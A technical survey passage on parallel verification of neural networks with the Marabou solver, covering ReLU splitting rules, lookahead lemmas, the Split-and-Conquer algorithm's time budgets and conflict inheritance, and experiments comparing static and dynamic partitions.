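In their experiment, eight workers checked 500 robustness queries on a binarized MNIST network with 784 inputs, with a 5,000-second limit per query. Polarity-based splitting solved 458, and cutting the input region in half solved 218. This is strong evidence for splitting on neurons rather than pixels in such a network. It is weaker evidence for choosing the neurons by polarity, since the experiment did not test other ways of choosing phase splits.

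Amir and colleagues also ran phase splits on an XNOR-Net, which mixes binarized layers with ordinary ones. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. It took about 9 seconds on average to prove that no counterexample existed (138 UNSAT queries) and about 1,300 seconds to find one (65 SAT queries).

### Learning which ReLU to split on

Wu et al. and Amir et al. use polarity to create subqueries for separate workers. Much of the later research, including lookahead branching, is instead about choosing splits inside a single solver. The two decisions are similar, but balanced subqueries don't directly help a solver on one core, because its running time depends on the total work.

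In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to train an agent that chooses which ReLU Marabou splits and which phase it tries first. At each split, the agent receives the bounds, polarity and BaBSR score of every ReLU, along with the search depth and the number of unfixed ReLUs. It first learned by imitating recorded runs of existing rules, then from its own runs.

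Swisa and Katz first gave the agent the same penalty for every split, but this did not guide it well. They switched to a penalty that arrives once the solver has finished everything below a split. If $k$ ReLUs were unfixed before the split, the reward is

$$-\frac{\text{number of splits made below}}{2^k-1}.$$

The penalty's denominator is the largest number of splits that could have been necessary, so the penalty is extremely small near the top of the tree. With 100 unfixed ReLUs, even a million splits give a penalty of only about $10^{-24}$, so the agent can learn much more from choices deep in the tree than from early ones. All the rules in the experiment, including the learned one, used pseudo-impact for the first three levels.

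The evaluation used ACAS Xu networks on single-CPU machines, with an hour per query. The mean times count each timeout as an hour.

| Rule | Safety queries solved (of 170) | Mean time | Robustness queries solved (of 2,970) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

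Swisa and Katz report that the agent cut the mean time by 5.88% to 56.20%. The largest reduction was relative to pseudo-impact, which did badly on these networks. Relative to polarity, the fastest of the existing rules on both sets, the reductions were about 10% and 6%. In the abstract, they also report a substantial reduction in iterations, but the agent needed more iterations than polarity on both sets, and more than BaBSR on the safety queries.

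Training the agent took about two hours for each set of queries. Compared with polarity, the agent saved about 3.7 hours in total on the safety queries and 17 hours on the robustness queries, more than the time spent on training. For a single query, training would take longer than the time it saved. Swisa and Katz trained a separate agent for each set and tested both only on ACAS Xu, so it is unclear how well either would work on a different kind of network.

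The table is also the best available test of polarity as a general splitting rule. Polarity does about as well as BaBSR, though it uses only two numbers per neuron. The tests ran on one processor, so its performance must come from smaller search trees or less work at each split, not from keeping parallel workers busy.

### Lookahead lemmas

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) uses trial splits to learn facts about the query rather than to choose where to split. Before the search begins, it tests both phases of every unfixed ReLU. Each test is much shorter than a trial in iterative propagation. In Marabou, a test runs one pass of DeepPoly bounds and a simplex check that stops after 400 steps.

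A test can produce two kinds of lemma. If a phase is impossible, the ReLU must be in the other one. If a phase is possible but forces a second ReLU into a particular phase, the solver records an implication. Swisa and Katz's paper contains a small network that shows how this works. It has the neurons

$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1),\qquad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

with $x_1$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. If $g_1$ is inactive, $x_1$ is at most 0, so $x_1-x_2$ is also at most 0 and $g_2$ is inactive. Reversing the implication, if $g_2$ is active, so is $g_1$. Swisa and Katz write that a solver that splits on $g_2$ first cannot deduce the phase of $g_1$ in either case, but the reversed implication supplies it when $g_2$ is active.

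The solver uses the lemmas in several ways:

- **Closing subproblems.** A Boolean satisfiability solver checks whether the phases chosen so far contradict the lemmas. If they do, the verifier drops that branch without computing any bounds.
- **Tightening bounds.** Every input puts a ReLU in one phase or the other, so a bound that holds in both phases holds everywhere. Suppose a neuron's input has the range $[-1,4]$, and testing another ReLU narrows it to $[0.5,3]$ in one phase and $[1,4]$ in the other. The input is then always at least 0.5, and the neuron is active.
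- **Shortening conflicts.** Suppose the solver learns that $g_1$ inactive, $g_2$ inactive and a third neuron active cannot occur together. Since $g_1$ inactive already implies $g_2$ inactive, it can leave out $g_2$. The shorter conflict applies to more branches.

If the search permanently fixes more ReLUs, the solver repeats the tests, because the tighter constraints may yield new lemmas. It does this only when no temporary choices are active, so that everything it derives holds for the whole query.

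Davis and Wu compared their method with a recent version of Marabou that already learns from conflicts, allowing 20 minutes per query:

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers, before and after | SAT answers, before and after | Share of time spent on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (163 queries) | 99, 124 | 24, 24 | 2.6% |
| MNIST (251 queries) | 102, 137 | 27, 29 | 19.2% |
| SafeNLP, language processing (1,076 queries) | 242, 266 | 596, 575 | under 0.1% |

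The method is clearly better at proving properties. On SafeNLP, however, it found 21 fewer counterexamples, so the total queries solved rose by only three. Davis and Wu attribute the loss to a change in search order, which can delay reaching the branch that contains a counterexample. The gain was much smaller in α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on a GPU. Over four sets of image queries, UNSAT answers rose from 405 to 414.

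On ACAS Xu, the tests took a median of about four seconds per query, whereas a full pass of iterative propagation could take ten minutes of computing time. It is not clear which use of the lemmas matters most, because Davis and Wu count how often each use succeeds but do not measure the solver's performance with each one switched off. On ACAS Xu, the check for contradictions closed only about 1% of the subproblems it examined, while the combined bounds tightened hundreds of ranges per query.

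Lemmas could be useful in a parallel run, although none of this creates subqueries for separate workers. *PICID* (2025) describes a conflict-learning version of Marabou that can also run Split-and-Conquer. It gives each subquery its own Boolean solver, so conflicts learned in one subquery are not shared with the others. Lemmas from tests on the undivided query hold in every subquery, for the same reason that a subquery can inherit its parent's conflicts. A parallel solver could therefore run the tests once and send the lemmas to every worker along with its subquery, although Davis and Wu do not report trying this.

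## Split-and-Conquer and its growing time budgets

Splitting a query requires a way to determine how many splits to make as well as which ones. The original cube-and-conquer method uses a cutoff rule based on an advance estimate of how hard each cube will be. Marabou's Split-and-Conquer algorithm instead determines the number during the run, by giving each subquery a time limit and dividing again only those that exceed it. A simpler form of this loop, in Marabou since 2019, started with the whole query and split only input ranges. In 2020, Wu and colleagues generalized it to work with any base solver and any way of dividing a query.

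### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm takes a query and four numbers: the initial number of subqueries $N_0$, the initial time budget $T_0$, the number of parts $N$ for each later division, and the timeout factor $F$.

```
1  divide the query into N0 subqueries and queue each with budget T0
2  while the queue is not empty:
3      take the next subquery and its budget t from the queue
4      run the base solver on the subquery for at most t seconds
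5      if the result is SAT, stop and answer SAT
6      if time ran out, divide the subquery into N parts
7          and queue each part with budget t × F
8  answer UNSAT
```

Line 1 divides the query before any solving starts. The division can cut input ranges or fix ReLU phases, and the rest of the algorithm is the same either way. Each queue entry pairs a subquery with its time budget, because the budget differs between rounds of division. New pairs go to the back of the queue, so the algorithm tries every initial subquery once before trying the parts of one that timed out.

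The algorithm only has to drop an UNSAT subquery, so it has no line for that case. A SAT result in line 5 ends the run at once.

Suppose four workers start on four subqueries with a budget of 5 seconds each. Three turn out to be UNSAT after 1 second, and the fourth times out. The algorithm divides it into four parts with budgets of 7.5 seconds each, and each part takes 1 second to prove UNSAT. The run ends after 6 seconds with the answer UNSAT.

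This example also shows why a parallel version cannot use line 2 as written. Between the first and fifth seconds, the queue is empty, but the fourth subquery is still running and will add four more subqueries to it. A worker that answered UNSAT as soon as it found the queue empty could therefore be wrong. Before answering UNSAT, the program has to wait until the queue is empty and no worker is running.

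Wu and colleagues also built a version for cloud computing, in which each subquery runs as a small program on a rented processor. If the program finishes in time, it returns its answer. Otherwise it splits its subquery and returns a list of new programs to run, one for each part.

### The four settings

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues used the same rules for all networks. They chose the values by trying combinations on a small subset of the benchmarks.

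| Parameter | 2020 setting | Effect of a smaller value | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N_0$ | Number of processors | Some workers have nothing to do at first | Finished workers find more subqueries waiting, but easy queries get more division than they need |
| $T_0$ | 10% of the network size, in seconds | Hard subqueries reach other workers sooner, but more calls time out | Fewer calls time out, but workers may wait longer for new subqueries |
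| $N$ | 4 | Each timeout adds fewer subqueries, so reaching small ones takes more rounds | Each timeout supplies more workers at once, but every part has its own start-up cost |
| $F$ | 1.5 | Budgets stay short and division continues for longer | Budgets soon become long and division slows down |

Wu and colleagues do not define network size. If it means the number of ReLUs, an ACAS Xu query starts with a budget of 30 seconds and the MNIST queries start with 10 to 40 seconds. The researchers do not publish results from their trials of other values, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

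Setting $N_0$ to the number of processors gives every worker a subquery at the start but leaves none in the queue, so a worker that finishes early must wait until another subquery times out. With 32 initial subqueries on eight processors, that worker could immediately take another from the queue. But on an easy query, most of the 32 would be unnecessary.

The choice of $N$ affects how many intermediate subqueries the solver tries. Two rounds of halving can produce the same four boxes as one division into four, but the solver then also runs on the two halves in between. This saves work if a half turns out to be easy enough to solve, and wastes work if both halves time out. In the cloud experiment, Wu and colleagues made $N$ depend on the number of workers $p$:

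$$N=2^{\lfloor(5+\log_2 p)/3\rfloor}.$$

This gives 4 subqueries for four workers, 8 for sixteen and 16 for a thousand. Each timeout creates more subqueries when there are more workers that need them.

The factor $F$ limits how much time a line of descendants can lose. A subquery that has been through $d$ later divisions has a budget of $T_0F^d$. The timed-out calls on the path to it took

$$T_0+T_0F+\dots+T_0F^{d-1}=T_0\,\frac{F^d-1}{F-1}$$

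seconds altogether. With $F=1.5$, this is always less than twice the current budget, and with $F=2$ it is less than the current budget. With a factor of 1, every budget would be the same and the lost time could grow to any multiple of it.

For ACAS Xu, the time budgets start at 30, 45, 67.5 and about 101 seconds, and the tenth is about 1,153 seconds. Ten timeouts in a row take about 3,400 seconds, so one hard part of the input region could time out at most ten times within the one-hour limit of the 2020 experiments, even if a worker was always free to take the next piece.

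A budget in seconds also makes the division depend on the machine. With a 30-second budget, a subquery that takes 29 seconds on one computer may take 31 on a slower one, which would then divide it into four. The default search procedure in Marabou 2.0 makes random choices, so even on the same machine a subquery may finish in one run and time out in another. Two runs of one query can thus produce different sets of subqueries, although both must reach the same answer if they finish.

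### How division and larger budgets work together

When a subquery times out, Split-and-Conquer divides it into parts that may be easier to solve and gives each part a larger time budget. How well this works depends mostly on the quality of the splits.

Consider a subquery that would take the base solver an hour. Suppose that it starts with a budget of 30 seconds and that every division into four produces parts that each take a quarter as long as the parent:

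| Times divided | Subqueries | Time each one needs | Budget | Result | Total solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,600 s | 30 s | Timeout | 30 s |
| 1 | 4 | 900 s | 45 s | Timeout | 180 s |
| 2 | 16 | 225 s | 67.5 s | Timeout | 1,080 s |
| 3 | 64 | 56.25 s | 101.25 s | Solved | 3,600 s |

In this case, with 64 free workers, the algorithm finishes in about 199 seconds, 18 times as fast as a single solver, which takes an hour. The total solver time is 4,890 seconds, about a third more than the single solver uses. Timed-out calls account for 1,290 seconds of that total, or 26%.

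If each part takes half as long to solve as its parent, the time budget becomes long enough after five divisions, when each subquery needs 112.5 seconds. By then there are 1,024 subqueries, and the total comes to about 45 hours of solver time for a problem that one solver could have finished in an hour. With enough workers, the whole process would still take under nine minutes, but eight workers would need more than five hours.

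If the splits do not help, the run can end only because the time budgets grow. After 12 divisions, the budget reaches an hour, and the algorithm would have created about 17 million subqueries that take an hour each. The algorithm still terminates in principle, but it would take too long to be practical.

In real splits, some parts become much easier than others, which can lead to more rounds of division even if the total work stays the same. Suppose each division in the first example instead produced two parts that took half as long as the parent and two that took almost no time. The hard parts would then time out in five rounds rather than three, and the run would need 125 calls to the base solver instead of 85.

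Termination also depends on the budget actually growing, as a bug in the SMT solver Z3 shows. Version 4.16.0 introduced a parallel mode that also uses growing budgets, but counts contradictions instead of seconds. Each worker starts with a budget of 1,000 contradictions and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever it runs out. After about 38 increases, the budget exceeded the largest value its variable could hold and fell from about 3.27 billion to 618 million. It then kept rising and falling instead of staying high. Workers could loop forever on any subproblem that needed a larger budget, and some easy problems that used to take less than a second never finished. The fix lets the budget grow to the variable's maximum, about 4.3 billion contradictions, and then keeps it there.

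### How many calls time out

Wu and colleagues describe each timed-out call as essentially wasted time. Their Theorem 2 shows that on an UNSAT query with $N\le N_0$, fewer than $1/N$ of the calls to the base solver time out.

The proof only needs a count of the subqueries. Let $t$ be the number of calls that time out. The first division creates $N_0$ subqueries, and every timeout creates $N$ more. The run answers UNSAT only after it has called the base solver once on each of them, so the total number of calls is

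$$n=N_0+Nt.$$

The fraction that time out is therefore

$$\frac{t}{n}=\frac{t}{N_0+Nt}<\frac1N,$$

because $N_0$ is positive. In the table above, 21 of the 85 calls time out, which is 24.7%. The fraction gets closer to $1/N$ as the number of timeouts grows, but never reaches it.

This count does not need the condition $N\le N_0$. Wu and colleagues need it because they draw the run as a tree with the original query at the top, and they count that query as a timed-out call even though the algorithm divides it without trying to solve it. Suppose $N_0=1$ and $N=4$, the only initial subquery times out, and its four parts are solved. One of the five real calls timed out, or 20%. Counting the original query as well gives two of six, or 33%, which is more than a quarter. The condition rules out such cases.

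The theorem requires the query to be UNSAT, because a SAT answer can end the run while subqueries are still waiting. For example, if the first call times out and the second finds a counterexample, half of the calls have timed out. The theorem also doesn't cover a run that reaches its overall time limit, for the same reason.

The proof does not depend on the base solver, the budgets or the quality of the splits. The bound holds even for the run with 17 million subqueries, so a small share of timeouts does not mean that the splitting is working well.

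### Lost calls and lost seconds

The theorem limits the number of calls that time out but not the time they take. In the earlier example with four workers, one of the eight calls, or 12.5%, times out. That call takes 5 seconds, the other three initial subqueries take 3 seconds in total, and the four later ones take 4 seconds in total. The single timeout therefore accounts for 5 of the 12 solver-seconds, or 42%.

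The share of lost time can be higher still for any choice of $N$, because a timed-out call always uses its entire budget, while a successful one may end almost immediately. If each of the seven successful calls took 0.01 seconds, the timeout would account for almost 99% of the solver time.

In the example, the 5 seconds lost on the fourth subquery delayed the answer, but they took no time away from other subqueries because the other three workers were idle. If the solver had divided that subquery at the start, and its parts had still taken 1 second each, four workers could have finished all seven subqueries in 2 seconds rather than 6.

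A shorter first budget would have saved part of that delay. With a budget of 2 seconds, the run would have taken 3 seconds. But with a budget of half a second, all four initial subqueries would have timed out, although three needed only another half second. The best budget depends on solving times that nobody knows in advance, and Wu and colleagues list adjusting the settings during the run as future work.

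### The parallel mode in Marabou 2.0

In Marabou 2.0, described by Wu and colleagues in 2024, the multi-thread manager runs the algorithm. It starts several copies of the complete solver and gives subqueries to whichever copies are idle. A separate component divides the queries, so developers can add a new way of splitting without changing the queue or the solver.

Marabou 2.0 can split a query by input ranges or by the phases of ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions. In the 2020 experiments, Wu and colleagues chose between the two methods separately for each set of benchmarks. With its default limit of ten inputs for splitting by input ranges, Marabou now selects the same methods automatically, splitting ACAS Xu queries by input ranges and image network queries by phases.

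According to Marabou's README file, the command-line options for the number of subqueries are exponents, so setting the initial number of divisions to 4 creates $2^4=16$ subqueries. The README's example uses 4 for both the initial and the later divisions, so every timeout adds 16 subqueries. Entering 2 gives the four parts used in 2020.

The published settings differ in most respects but agree on the timeout factor:

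| Where the settings come from | $N_0$ | $T_0$ | $N$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiments, 2020 | Number of processors | 10% of network size, in seconds | 4 | 1.5 |
| Cloud experiment, 2020 | Not given | 5 s | 4 to 16 | 1.5 |
| Example in the README | 16 | 5 s | 16 | 1.5 |
| Defaults in the Python interface | 1 | 5 s | 4 | 1.5 |

The last row comes from Marabou's Python documentation. With these defaults, the solver first tries to solve the whole query for 5 seconds while any other workers wait. This is sensible if most queries are easy, because they never need to be divided. Harder queries take 5 seconds longer, which matters little if they then run for an hour.

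The README also recommends Split-and-Conquer only above about 30 threads. For fewer threads, it recommends the portfolio mode, which Marabou uses if the user asks for several workers without choosing Split-and-Conquer. This is a change from 2020, when the main experiments ran Split-and-Conquer on eight cores. A likely reason is the newer search procedure, whose random choices make running times vary more and so make a portfolio more useful. The README gives no measurements to support the figure of 30.

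The algorithm appears not to have changed since. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a tutorial by one of the tool's developers, uses the same options as the README to start the parallel mode. It describes the Python documentation as outdated, so the defaults in the table may no longer be current. The tutorial also shows that Marabou still cannot produce proofs of UNSAT answers while running Split-and-Conquer, which the 2024 paper listed as unfinished work.

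### What a timed-out call can leave behind

In the basic algorithm, the only result of a timed-out call is the decision to divide. The base solver may have closed thousands of branches by then, but the workers that receive the parts start from nothing. Several kinds of information could survive:

- **Bounds and fixed phases.** If the solver has shown that a neuron is active on the whole box, it is also active on every smaller box. Passing this on saves little if ordinary bound propagation found it, because the child can repeat that step quickly. It saves more if the fact took a longer search.
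- **Statistics for choosing splits.** Marabou's default rule, pseudo-impact, relies on a record of the search so far, and a new call has none. The parent's record would probably be a reasonable first guess for its children, and a bad guess could cost time but could not make an answer wrong.
- **The position in the search.** A child could repeat the parent's case splits and continue from the same place. Marabou's Python interface has an option called `restoreTreeStates`, which judging by its name does something like this, but the option is off by default.
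- **Closed branches.** Each branch that the solver has proved UNSAT rules out one combination of phases. The children can skip that combination.

The last kind is the only one with published measurements.

### Passing conflicts from parent to child

Elsaleh and colleagues record a conflict each time Marabou proves a branch UNSAT. The conflict lists the phases the solver chose on the way to that branch. When a subquery times out, they split its box at the midpoint of the widest input range, and both halves inherit all the conflicts found by their ancestors.

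Inheritance is sound because the child's box lies inside the parent's. Suppose the phases $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_k$ form a conflict for the parent, meaning no solution of the parent has all of them. Both queries have the same network and forbidden outputs, so every solution of the child also solves the parent. Therefore no solution of the child has all of these phases either.

This works even if the parent did not finish. A timeout leaves some branches open, but every recorded conflict has its own complete proof.

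The running example, which asks whether $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ can reach 3.5, shows what a child gains. Suppose the solver uses interval bounds and closes two branches before its time runs out:

1. $h_1$ inactive
2. $h_1$ active and $h_2$ inactive

The algorithm then cuts the box at $x_1=0$. On the half with $x_1\ge0$, interval bounds alone still allow $y$ to reach 4. But the first conflict forces $h_1$ to be active, and the second then forces $h_2$ to be active, so this subquery needs no case splits. A single linear program shows that $y=2x_1$ cannot exceed 2.

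The second conflict is longer than it needs to be. If $h_2$ is inactive, $y$ cannot exceed 2 whatever the phase of $h_1$, so "$h_2$ inactive" would be enough by itself. Elsaleh and colleagues do not try to shorten their conflicts because finding the unnecessary phases takes extra analysis, which they leave for later work.

As with lookahead lemmas, a Boolean satisfiability solver checks the phases fixed so far. Marabou drops a branch if its phases include every phase in an inherited conflict. If they include all but one, unit propagation fixes the last neuron in the opposite phase, and Marabou adds this as a new constraint.

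To test input splitting, Elsaleh and colleagues took 680 queries from a procedure that trains a neural network to certify the safe behaviour of a spacecraft docking controller. They excluded 189 that Marabou solved without division, since inheritance cannot affect those. For the other 491, the first call had a budget of 5 seconds, each division multiplied the budget by 1.5, and each query had 1,200 seconds in total.

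| | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per query | 84.1 s | 43.9 s |
| Queries solved (of 491) | 489 | 491 |
| Conflicts recorded, on average | – | 7.9 |
| Branches dropped or phases forced, on average | – | 1.7 |

The total time fell from about 11.5 hours to 6, a speedup of 1.92. The two queries that ran out of time account for at most 40 minutes of that difference. The totals leave out 189 easy queries, but these took at most 5 seconds each, so including them would lower the speedup only to about 1.88.

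Surprisingly, fewer than two uses of a conflict save 40 seconds on average. This may be partly because a conflict with few phases can remove a large part of the search. The time budgets may also magnify small savings. If inheritance shortens a call after the first split from 7.7 seconds to 7.4, the call finishes within its 7.5-second budget, and the algorithm avoids creating two more subqueries with budgets of 11.25 seconds each. Elsaleh and colleagues do not separate these effects, and all the queries come from one training procedure, so the factor of 1.92 may not carry over to other networks.

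A second experiment gave a smaller gain. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation that leaves an MNIST classifier's answer unchanged by checking a series of perturbation limits. A conflict found for a larger limit also holds for every smaller one. Over 1,000 images, inheriting conflicts reduced the mean time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185. The solver recorded many more conflicts in this experiment, about 107 per image, so the number of conflicts is a poor guide to how much time they save.

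### What separate workers would need

Elsaleh and colleagues ran their experiment as a sequential search. After a timeout, the program finishes one half of the box before starting the other, and it keeps all the conflicts in one place. Their results therefore do not include any overhead from sending conflicts between workers.

A parallel version could still use the same conflicts. In the sequential program, the second half of a split inherits conflicts only from its ancestors, not from the first half, so running both halves at the same time would lose none of them. The simplest way to do this would be to add a list of conflicts to each queue entry, alongside the subquery and its budget. Workers would then receive the conflicts with the subquery and would not need to communicate while solving.

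The list grows with every division, and each timeout makes $N$ copies of it. With eight conflicts this hardly matters, but long searches could record far more. The program would then have to discard some, and it would make sense to keep the short ones.

Workers would also need a common way to identify the neurons in shared conflicts. Before solving a subquery, Marabou merges variables that are always equal and removes constant ones, which renumbers the rest. Two workers with different boxes may therefore use different numbers for the same neuron. Conflicts would have to identify neurons by their position in the original network, and each worker would translate those positions into its own numbering.

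Sharing between siblings is harder, because a conflict found in one box may not hold in another. It is easier if the algorithm splits by phase. Suppose a worker on the subquery with $h_1$ active proves that $h_2$ cannot be inactive. The combination "$h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive" is then a conflict for the whole query, and any other worker can use it. Such conflicts contain only phases, so they cannot include a cut through an input range. The Boolean solver would need an extra variable for each cut, or each conflict would need a label identifying the box in which it holds.

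Research on other solvers suggests that such exchanges can take a lot of time. *Parallelising Lazy Clause Generation with Trail Sharing* (Davies and Stuckey, 2025) studies CP-SAT, a constraint solver that also learns from conflicts. It notes that dividing the search in such a solver leads to heavy communication, a lot of repeated work, or both. One of its remedies is to move a subproblem to another worker if the facts its current worker has learned seem unsuitable for it. In Split-and-Conquer, the worker that ran the parent would be a natural choice for one of the children because it already has the conflicts. The other $N-1$ children would still need copies, unless the same worker ran them one after another, which would lose the benefit of parallel solving.

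## Fixed and adaptive partitions compared

A static partition is a list of subqueries that the solver creates before it starts solving and never changes, so one worker keeps a slow subquery until it has an answer. In a dynamic partition, the worker stops working on a slow subquery after a while, and the solver splits it into smaller subqueries for several workers. Workers can take subqueries from a shared queue in both cases.

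Split-and-Conquer can use a fixed or an adaptive partition. Wu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that setting the first time limit, $T_0$, to infinity removes the dynamic part of the algorithm. The algorithm divides a subquery further only after it times out, so the only subqueries are then the $N_0$ initial ones, and the settings $N$ and $F$ have no effect.

### How one slow subquery delays a run

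Suppose $p$ workers solve a static partition of an UNSAT query, taking a new subquery whenever they finish one. If the solving times add up to $W$ and the longest is $t_{\max}$, the running time $T$ satisfies

$$\max\left(\frac Wp,\;t_{\max}\right)\;\le\;T\;\le\;\frac Wp+\left(1-\frac1p\right)t_{\max}.$$

The lower bound holds because $p$ workers cannot do $W$ seconds of work in less than $W/p$ seconds, and no run can end before its longest subquery does. For the upper bound, if the subquery that finishes last takes $t$ seconds, it started after at most $(W-t)/p$ seconds, because all the workers were busy until then. The run therefore takes at most $W/p+(1-1/p)\,t$ seconds, and $t$ is at most $t_{\max}$.

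A static partition therefore works well if its longest subquery is short compared with $W/p$. Otherwise one subquery, called a straggler, may still be running when the other workers have nothing left to do.

Suppose eight workers start on eight boxes. Seven boxes take 10 seconds each, and the eighth takes 800. With a fixed partition, the run takes 800 seconds, and seven workers are idle for 790 of them.

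Now suppose that the solver uses a first budget of 20 seconds and a timeout factor of 1.5, and that it can divide any box into four parts that each take a quarter as long. The run then goes as follows:

1. After 20 seconds, the eighth box times out and becomes four parts that need 200 seconds each.
2. After 50 seconds, these time out too and become 16 parts that need 50 seconds each.
3. The budget is now 45 seconds, so the 16 parts also time out, eight of them after 95 seconds and the other eight after 140.
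4. The resulting 64 parts need 12.5 seconds each, and the workers finish them after 240 seconds.

| Partition | Time to the answer | Total solver time |
|---|---|---|
| Static, 8 subqueries | 800 s | 870 s |
| Dynamic, first budget 20 s | 240 s | 1,730 s |
| Dynamic, first budget 25 s | 162.5 s | 1,045 s |
| Static, 128 subqueries | about 109 s | 870 s |

The dynamic run is more than three times as fast as the static run with eight subqueries, but it spends half of its solver time on calls that time out. Most of that time goes to 16 calls that needed only another five seconds to finish. With a first budget of 25 seconds, the third-round budget is 56.25 seconds, so those calls finish.

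The last row of the table shows a static partition that divides each of the eight boxes into 16 parts at the start. It is the fastest because it has no timeouts, but its time depends on two assumptions. The first is that dividing an easy box also divides its solving time. If each of the 112 parts of the easy boxes still took 10 seconds, the run would take 240 seconds, the same as the first dynamic run. The second is that the eighth box is equally hard everywhere. If one of its 16 parts needed nearly all of the 800 seconds, that part would become a straggler, whereas a dynamic solver would keep dividing it.

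### Practical arguments for each

Static partitions are simple to distribute. A program can send each machine its share of the subqueries, and the machines only have to return their answers. If one machine fails, another can repeat its share. A dynamic solver needs a shared queue that changes throughout the run.

A static partition is also easier to reproduce because its subqueries are the same in every run, whereas a dynamic partition can vary between runs when its budgets are set in seconds. *Cubing for Tuning* avoids this variation by limiting the number of decisions the solver makes, an option that Wu and colleagues added to Marabou.

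The main weakness of a static partition is that someone has to choose its size before knowing how hard the query is. Creating it can also take too long. In the same paper's experiments, the program ran out of time or memory while still producing cubes for 16 of 73 very hard Boolean formulas. This was not a problem for neural networks, since Marabou created 4,096 subqueries in less than a second.

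### The experiment with 4,096 fixed subqueries

The most direct evidence comes from *Cubing for Tuning*, which ran three configurations of Marabou on the same queries. The static configuration solved 4,096 subqueries with no individual time limits. The dynamic configuration used Split-and-Conquer, starting with 16 subqueries. The third started with the same 4,096 subqueries as the static one, but first used some of them to tune the solver's settings. Each run had seven workers on eight cores and a one-hour time limit.

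The first of the two query sets contains 235 queries about whether a particular pattern of active and inactive neurons guarantees a particular classification. The second contains 259 queries about whether a navigation network can send a robot into an infinite loop.

| | Static | Tuned | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial subqueries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16 |
| Activation-pattern queries solved (of 235) | 163 | 216 | 216 |
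| Mean time when solved | about 920 s | about 155 s | about 240 s |
| Robot-navigation queries solved (of 259) | 259 | 259 | 258 |
| Mean time when solved | about 50 s | about 40 s | about 60 s |

The numbers of solved queries come from the version Wu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference. The extended version lists every query, and in that list the static configuration solved 167 activation-pattern queries, not 163. The mean times come from the same list because the published totals appear to mix units. The published total for the static runs on the activation-pattern queries is 1,206,538 seconds, but 235 runs of an hour each would take only 846,000 seconds.

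### Why the static partition missed so many counterexamples

Every activation-pattern query that any configuration solved was SAT. The dynamic mode's advantage on these queries therefore comes from how soon a worker tries a subquery in which a counterexample is easy to find, and is unrelated to stragglers in UNSAT proofs.

In the static configuration, each worker works on a subquery until it solves it. If the first seven subqueries take an hour each, the workers never try the other 4,089. In the dynamic configuration, each worker moves on when its budget runs out, so the solver tries many subqueries briefly before spending longer on any of them. If one subquery in a hundred quickly yields a counterexample, about a hundred short attempts will usually find one.

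The tuned configuration also begins with short attempts, as part of its search for better settings:

1. It picks a subquery and one of 12 combinations of settings at random, and runs the base solver for at most 50 decisions.
2. If the result is SAT, the whole run ends. If the result is UNSAT after at least 10 decisions, the program keeps the subquery as a test problem. It sets aside subqueries that exceed the limit, and divides them into eight parts each if it runs out of others to try.
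3. Once it has 30 test problems, it looks for the settings that solve them with the fewest decisions in total.
4. It collects 15 harder test problems and uses them to compare the new settings with the default ones.
5. It solves the remaining subqueries without a limit. If the new settings did better in step 4, it uses only those. If not, it tries them briefly on each subquery before going back to the default.

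Each of the 12 combinations sets how often the base solver splits on a neuron rather than an input, and how it ranks neurons. The four frequencies range from every split to every tenth, and the three ranking methods are pseudo-impact, BaBSR and polarity.

The random search in step 3 always moves to settings with a lower cost, and moves from cost $c$ to a higher cost $c'$ with probability $e^{\beta(c-c')}$, so a larger $\beta$ makes moves to worse settings less likely. These moves help the search leave settings that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

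Tuning did not help on the activation-pattern queries, because the program found better settings for none of them. The program still solved 216, because it found counterexamples for about 190 of them while sampling test problems. It solved one query in 0.9 seconds that the static configuration could not solve in an hour. When sampling found no counterexample, the run usually took two to four minutes longer than the static one because of the time spent sampling.

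Wu and colleagues also ran the tuned configuration with a single worker and a four-hour limit. It solved 209 of the 235 queries, while ordinary sequential Marabou solved 113. Short attempts therefore help a lot on these queries even without parallelism.

Going by the individual results, the dynamic mode solved 61 queries that the static mode did not, and the static mode solved 12 that the dynamic mode did not. On one of those 12, the static mode found a counterexample in 19 seconds, while the dynamic mode ran for the full hour without finding one. Together, the tuned and dynamic configurations found counterexamples for 230 of the 235 queries, so almost none of the patterns guarantee the classification they seemed to predict.

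### Where the static partition did better

Many of the robot-navigation queries are UNSAT, so they are a better test of how the two modes divide the work of a proof. The static mode was slightly faster on average, but the modes differed widely on individual queries, and the following UNSAT examples show the range. The second column gives sequential Marabou's solving time for the undivided query on one core.

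| Query | Undivided, one core | Static, seven workers | Dynamic, seven workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| id267.ep95713 | 0.1 s | 17 s | 0.3 s |
| id535.ep91323 | 285 s | 65 s | 14 s |
| id540.ep57775 | 4,936 s | 708 s | 2,344 s |
| id81.ep97833 | 2,134 s | 185 s | over an hour |

Dividing the first query too much makes it slower to solve. One core can solve it almost at once, but the static configuration has to start the solver on 4,096 subqueries, and its seven workers take 17 seconds. They spend about 0.03 seconds on each subquery, probably almost all of it on starting the solver.

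The last two results are more surprising, because dynamic division is supposed to help with hard queries. On id540.ep57775, the dynamic run used more than three times as much solver time as sequential Marabou. On id81.ep97833, seven workers did not finish within an hour, although one core had solved the query in 36 minutes without dividing it. This is the only robot-navigation query that the dynamic mode failed to solve.

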